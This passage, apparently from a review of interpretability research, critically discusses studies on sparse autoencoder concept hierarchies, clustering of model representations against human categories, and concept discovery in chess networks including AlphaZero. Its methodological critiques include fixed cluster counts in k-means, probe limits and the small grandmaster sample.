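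Nesting can also lose fine distinctions. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a nested dictionary that already has a feature for what several narrow concepts share. If a narrow feature adds a detail of size α, firing it reduces the squared error by α² but adds a penalty of λ, so it fires only when λ is less than α². A strong penalty can so preserve the broad concept but drop faint distinctions within it. This assumes that training puts the shared feature first, which requires further conditions on the data or the training.

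Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues tested current methods on images in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). The features generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but absorption systematically damaged these hierarchies, both when broad features did not activate and in a more gradual form. For language models, the evidence still comes largely from spelling tasks. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, measures absorption and splitting with the same first-letter task.

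Even a perfectly nested dictionary might not contain human concepts, because training favors features that help reconstruct the network's activations, and people may care about distinctions that contribute little to those activations.

### Comparing categories directly

We can also test whether a model groups things as people do without using a dictionary. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from 1970s psychology experiments. They took the internal values for each item from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the method needs access to those values. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories.

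Adjusted mutual information measures how well the two partitions agree, with a score of about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical partitions. At each model's best layer, the score was typically about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size.

When two partitions have the same number of cells, one can refine the other only if they are identical. A score of 0.55 therefore means that the clusters cut across human categories. But fixing the number of clusters also prevented the method from finding a clean refinement. If a model's most natural grouping separated songbirds from waterfowl, k-means would have had to merge other groups to keep the number of clusters the same. The score also doesn't measure whether the human categories can be recovered from the internal values, which is trivially possible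 if every item has different values.

Shani and colleagues also tested typicality, for example whether a model's values for "bird" are closer to those for "robin" than to those for "penguin". The rank correlation with human judgments (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. This simple measure of closeness doesn't recover typicality, but another function of the same values might.

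The further conclusion that models organize concepts more efficiently than people is weaker. The efficiency score depends partly on how widely a category's members are spread out in the model's own internal space. K-means chooses clusters to reduce that spread, so the human categories were at a disadvantage. None of these comparisons involves an intervention, so they don't show whether a model uses its clusters for anything.

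### Chess concepts that people lacked

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". The result suggests that the concepts become harder to extract, but, as with other probes, it doesn't settle whether they are still recoverable or whether the network uses them to choose a move.

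Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people might learn from AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself. A later version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares this to finding a needle in a haystack because there are so many possible internal representations. The method uses optimization to find directions in AlphaZero's internal values that represent concepts. It then keeps a concept only if another AI system can learn it from examples and it contains information missing from human games.

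Four grandmasters tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four improved. This suggests that people can learn at least part of a concept they previously lacked, so a concept missing from human practice may still be translatable. The evidence is limited because the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions. The players may have learned AlphaZero's concepts or become better at guessing what kind of move it prefers.

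Schut and colleagues also amplified the concepts' directions inside the network, which gives evidence about their causal role that the grandmasters' scores can't. But they had already excluded the concepts that were hardest to teach by requiring that another system could learn each one, so the study could not have found a concept that people are unable to learn.
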